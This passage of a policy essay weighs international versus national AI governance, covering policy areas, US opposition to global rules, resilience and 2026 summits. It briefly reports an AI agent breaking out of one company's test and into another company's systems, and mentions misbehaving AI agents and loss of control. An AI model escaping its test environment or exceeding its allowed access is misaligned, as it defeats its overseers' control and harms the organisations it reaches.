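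Being the first to build a more advanced AI system may also matter less than the competitors think. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. On that view, a lead of a few months would often be worth little, because hospitals, factories and armies would take years to use the new system well. This reasoning is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because software can carry them out without an organization having to change first.

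Rivals can still share some safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that some safety advances bring little competitive advantage, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Research on preventing model theft is a plausible example. Research on making agents follow instructions is a less plausible one, because it also improves the product.

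### Job loss and faulty decisions

If a company in Manila replaces its call-centre staff with an American AI service, the harm crosses a border, but the Philippine government can respond by paying benefits, funding training or taxing the service. It has a strong reason to act because the workers vote. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. AI will make some of those workers more productive rather than replace them, but even large job losses would not by themselves require countries to adopt a common employment policy.

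Lost tax revenue is a better reason to coordinate. The Philippines may collect no tax on the American provider's profits, and would then have to support the unemployed from a smaller tax base. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, though the United States later won its own companies an exemption from the main rules. A similar agreement on AI profits could help pay for the adjustment, but it would not prevent the job losses.

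Governments can also address most of the problem of biased AI decisions on their own, and local knowledge matters. An American test for racial bias might miss caste discrimination by a lending program in India. Victims have more difficulty seeking compensation from a foreign company because, as Tran observes, the rules on liability and compensation for cross-border AI harm remain underdeveloped.

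Countries have more reason to coordinate when many of them depend on the same AI model. Suppose ten national health services each have a 2% chance of a serious AI failure this year. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero, and the services still working can help the others. If they all use one model and the failure would come from a fault in that model, the chance that all ten fail together is 2%. Each country's own risk is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, none of the other services can help. Bengio and colleagues warn that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, so buying from different companies may not be enough to prevent simultaneous failures.

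### Nine policies

Governments cannot sign a treaty against "loss of control" without deciding what it should require. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, therefore compared policies instead of risks. They used four factors that give states a reason to act internationally:

- **Cross-border externalities:** one country's choices affect people in another.
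- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies can avoid strict rules by moving.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** some governments lack the staff or equipment to oversee AI.
- **Interoperability:** national rules need to fit together, so that a test or label from one country is useful in another.

They applied these factors to nine areas of policy.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefits of acting internationally |
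|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Showing where text, images or video came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Recording failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing dangers | Strong |
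| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Tracing the data that developers train on | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who can obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment by AI systems | Lower or mixed |

The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* concludes that governments should handle the four weaker areas nationally, or at least with less internationalization. Chips are one of these areas. Although they are physical goods that cross borders, a handful of countries control the supply of the most advanced ones and can restrict exports without the rest of the world's consent.

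The four factors support different kinds of coordination. Externalities and arbitrage are reasons for common limits. Uneven capacity may be a reason only for aid, and interoperability only for agreement on definitions and file formats. A policy can therefore have strong international benefits without needing a treaty.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the five strong areas have become harder to put into practice. Many rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now also improve results by giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer, so the amount used in training is a weaker indicator of what the model can do. Supervising computing providers is still useful because running thousands of agents also takes a lot of computing power. Content provenance is difficult because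 people can often remove or alter the digital watermarks that identify AI-generated material.

The case for monitoring incidents has grown stronger since 2024, when an AI agent breaking out of one company's test and into another company was still a hypothetical example. The European Union, South Korea and California have also introduced requirements for advanced or high-impact AI, so a company may soon have to report the same failure to several authorities in several formats. A common reporting form would save work and let officials compare cases.

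The World Internet Conference's study, whose leaders come from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, proposes five areas for joint work: evaluations, verification of safety commitments, incident response, agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. It leaves out military AI, where agreement would probably be hardest. Two of the five areas closely match the Oxford list. A largely Chinese group and a largely Western one both chose evaluations and incident reporting, which suggests that these are good places to begin, though neither group speaks for a government.

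### The costs of coordination

Bengio and colleagues list the same four problems as the Oxford paper when they explain why countries might coordinate. The two sources are not fully independent, because Stephen Clare worked on both. Bengio and colleagues also list drawbacks. Coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves less room to experiment with different rules. It can also take years of negotiation between countries with different priorities, and can make it harder to adapt rules to local conditions. They recommend no policy and leave open where coordination is needed and what form it should take.

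The drawbacks of coordination vary from risk to risk. Losing the chance to experiment matters for lending programs, which a government can withdraw if they don't work. It matters much less for pandemics, because no country would want to learn by going through one.

Coordination does not require identical rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Two countries could use different tests for dangerous biological knowledge, as long as both tests worked and neither left a gap an attacker could use.

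### The case for national control

The American government is the most prominent defender of national control. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that there were no grounds for pausing development or limiting it through new global bodies, and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

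In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, made a more positive case based on what he called "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he urged governments to approach AI mainly as an opportunity. He measured their sovereignty by their ability to contribute to new breakthroughs, and did not think they needed to build every part of the technology at home.

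National rules are probably the right answer for AI's effects on employment and for most biased decisions. Voters can remove a national government that regulates badly, but not an international agency. A country that delays a useful medical system also does harm.

The argument is weaker for biological misuse and loss of control, because a country's own rules cannot stop a dangerous test abroad. The United States also coordinates when it sees an advantage. Helberg was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, is framed around supply-chain security and economic advantage.

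### Resilience, or waiting for a crisis

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence and argue that institutions need serious reform. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers, for example, is safer from criminals, hostile states and misbehaving AI agents, so its government can prepare without knowing which threat to expect.

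Resilience reduces the need for coordination, especially against cyberattacks, and a government can start building it today without other countries' agreement. But it is a poor substitute for coordination where one failure could overwhelm every country's defences. It also does little to slow an AI race, and might even encourage one if leaders believed their countries could survive the result.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, but think rapid progress towards global governance may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging. They cite the nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They do not welcome a crisis, and they warn that rules made after one are often bad, so they want governments to prepare draft treaties with agreed "red lines", give AI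 safety institutes formal emergency powers, develop ways to shut models down, and set up private channels between rivals.

History only partly supports their argument. Someone who studies crises will naturally find the agreements that followed them, but other agreements came before any disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before the ozone hole had caused a disaster. Agreement can also be slow after a crisis. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread.

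The Hugging Face break-in, four months after the Chatham House study, was a small test of the study's argument that only a much larger shock would produce a binding international agreement. The break-in helped bring AI to the Security Council but has not led to such an agreement, which fits the argument. It also supports the study's advice to prepare, because governments could have used the attention to adopt a reporting agreement if they had had a draft ready in July.

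### Coordination in December 2026

In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Despite this growing political interest, governments have agreed to only modest action.

| Arrangement | What it does | Place on the scale of coordination |
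|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Lets all countries discuss AI | Sharing information |
| UN scientific panel; *International AI Safety Report* | Review research on AI | Assessing evidence |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Lets government experts compare and test methods | Sharing information, working towards common standards |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Sets out principles for leaders to sign | Short of common standards |
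| Bridgetown summit | Asked states to begin talks on a common framework | A proposal for common standards |
| EU AI Act | Binds companies that sell AI in 27 countries | Binding limits and joint enforcement, within one region |
| White House Accord | Records companies' promises to one government | Not coordination between states |

The UN set up its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, and 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In its first themed brief, published on 22 November, the panel recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models are often less capable and less safe in languages such as Caribbean creoles. The panel can inform governments, as the UN's climate panel does, but has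 no power to limit what anyone builds.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It called on states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres urged states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing them. The summit's Call to Action mostly asks for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, which would help them test and use AI but would not restrain the leading developers.

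Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in an interview that her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign AI models in an emergency. She wants this to be a condition of sale. Such a switch could protect Barbadians from a faulty service they bought, but it would not stop an AI agent in another country from attacking a Barbadian bank. In that case she wants the developer to pay, but Barbados would need help from a foreign court or government to collect the money.

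Other leaders want stronger measures. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets. This is so far only a suggestion, but if several large markets did it together, they would put pressure on outsiders much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it can say so more easily while American opposition makes a demanding agreement unlikely.

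The EU has gone furthest, because its AI Office can enforce common rules on general-purpose models. But most leading developers are outside the EU, and it is doubtful that the office has authority over tests of models that never reach the European market. No international body can inspect AI laboratories around the world the way nuclear inspectors visit civilian reactors.

In September 2026, American companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. If the auditors are independent and the companies act on their findings, people abroad will be safer too. But no other state is a party to the accord, and no other state can hold the companies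 to their promises.
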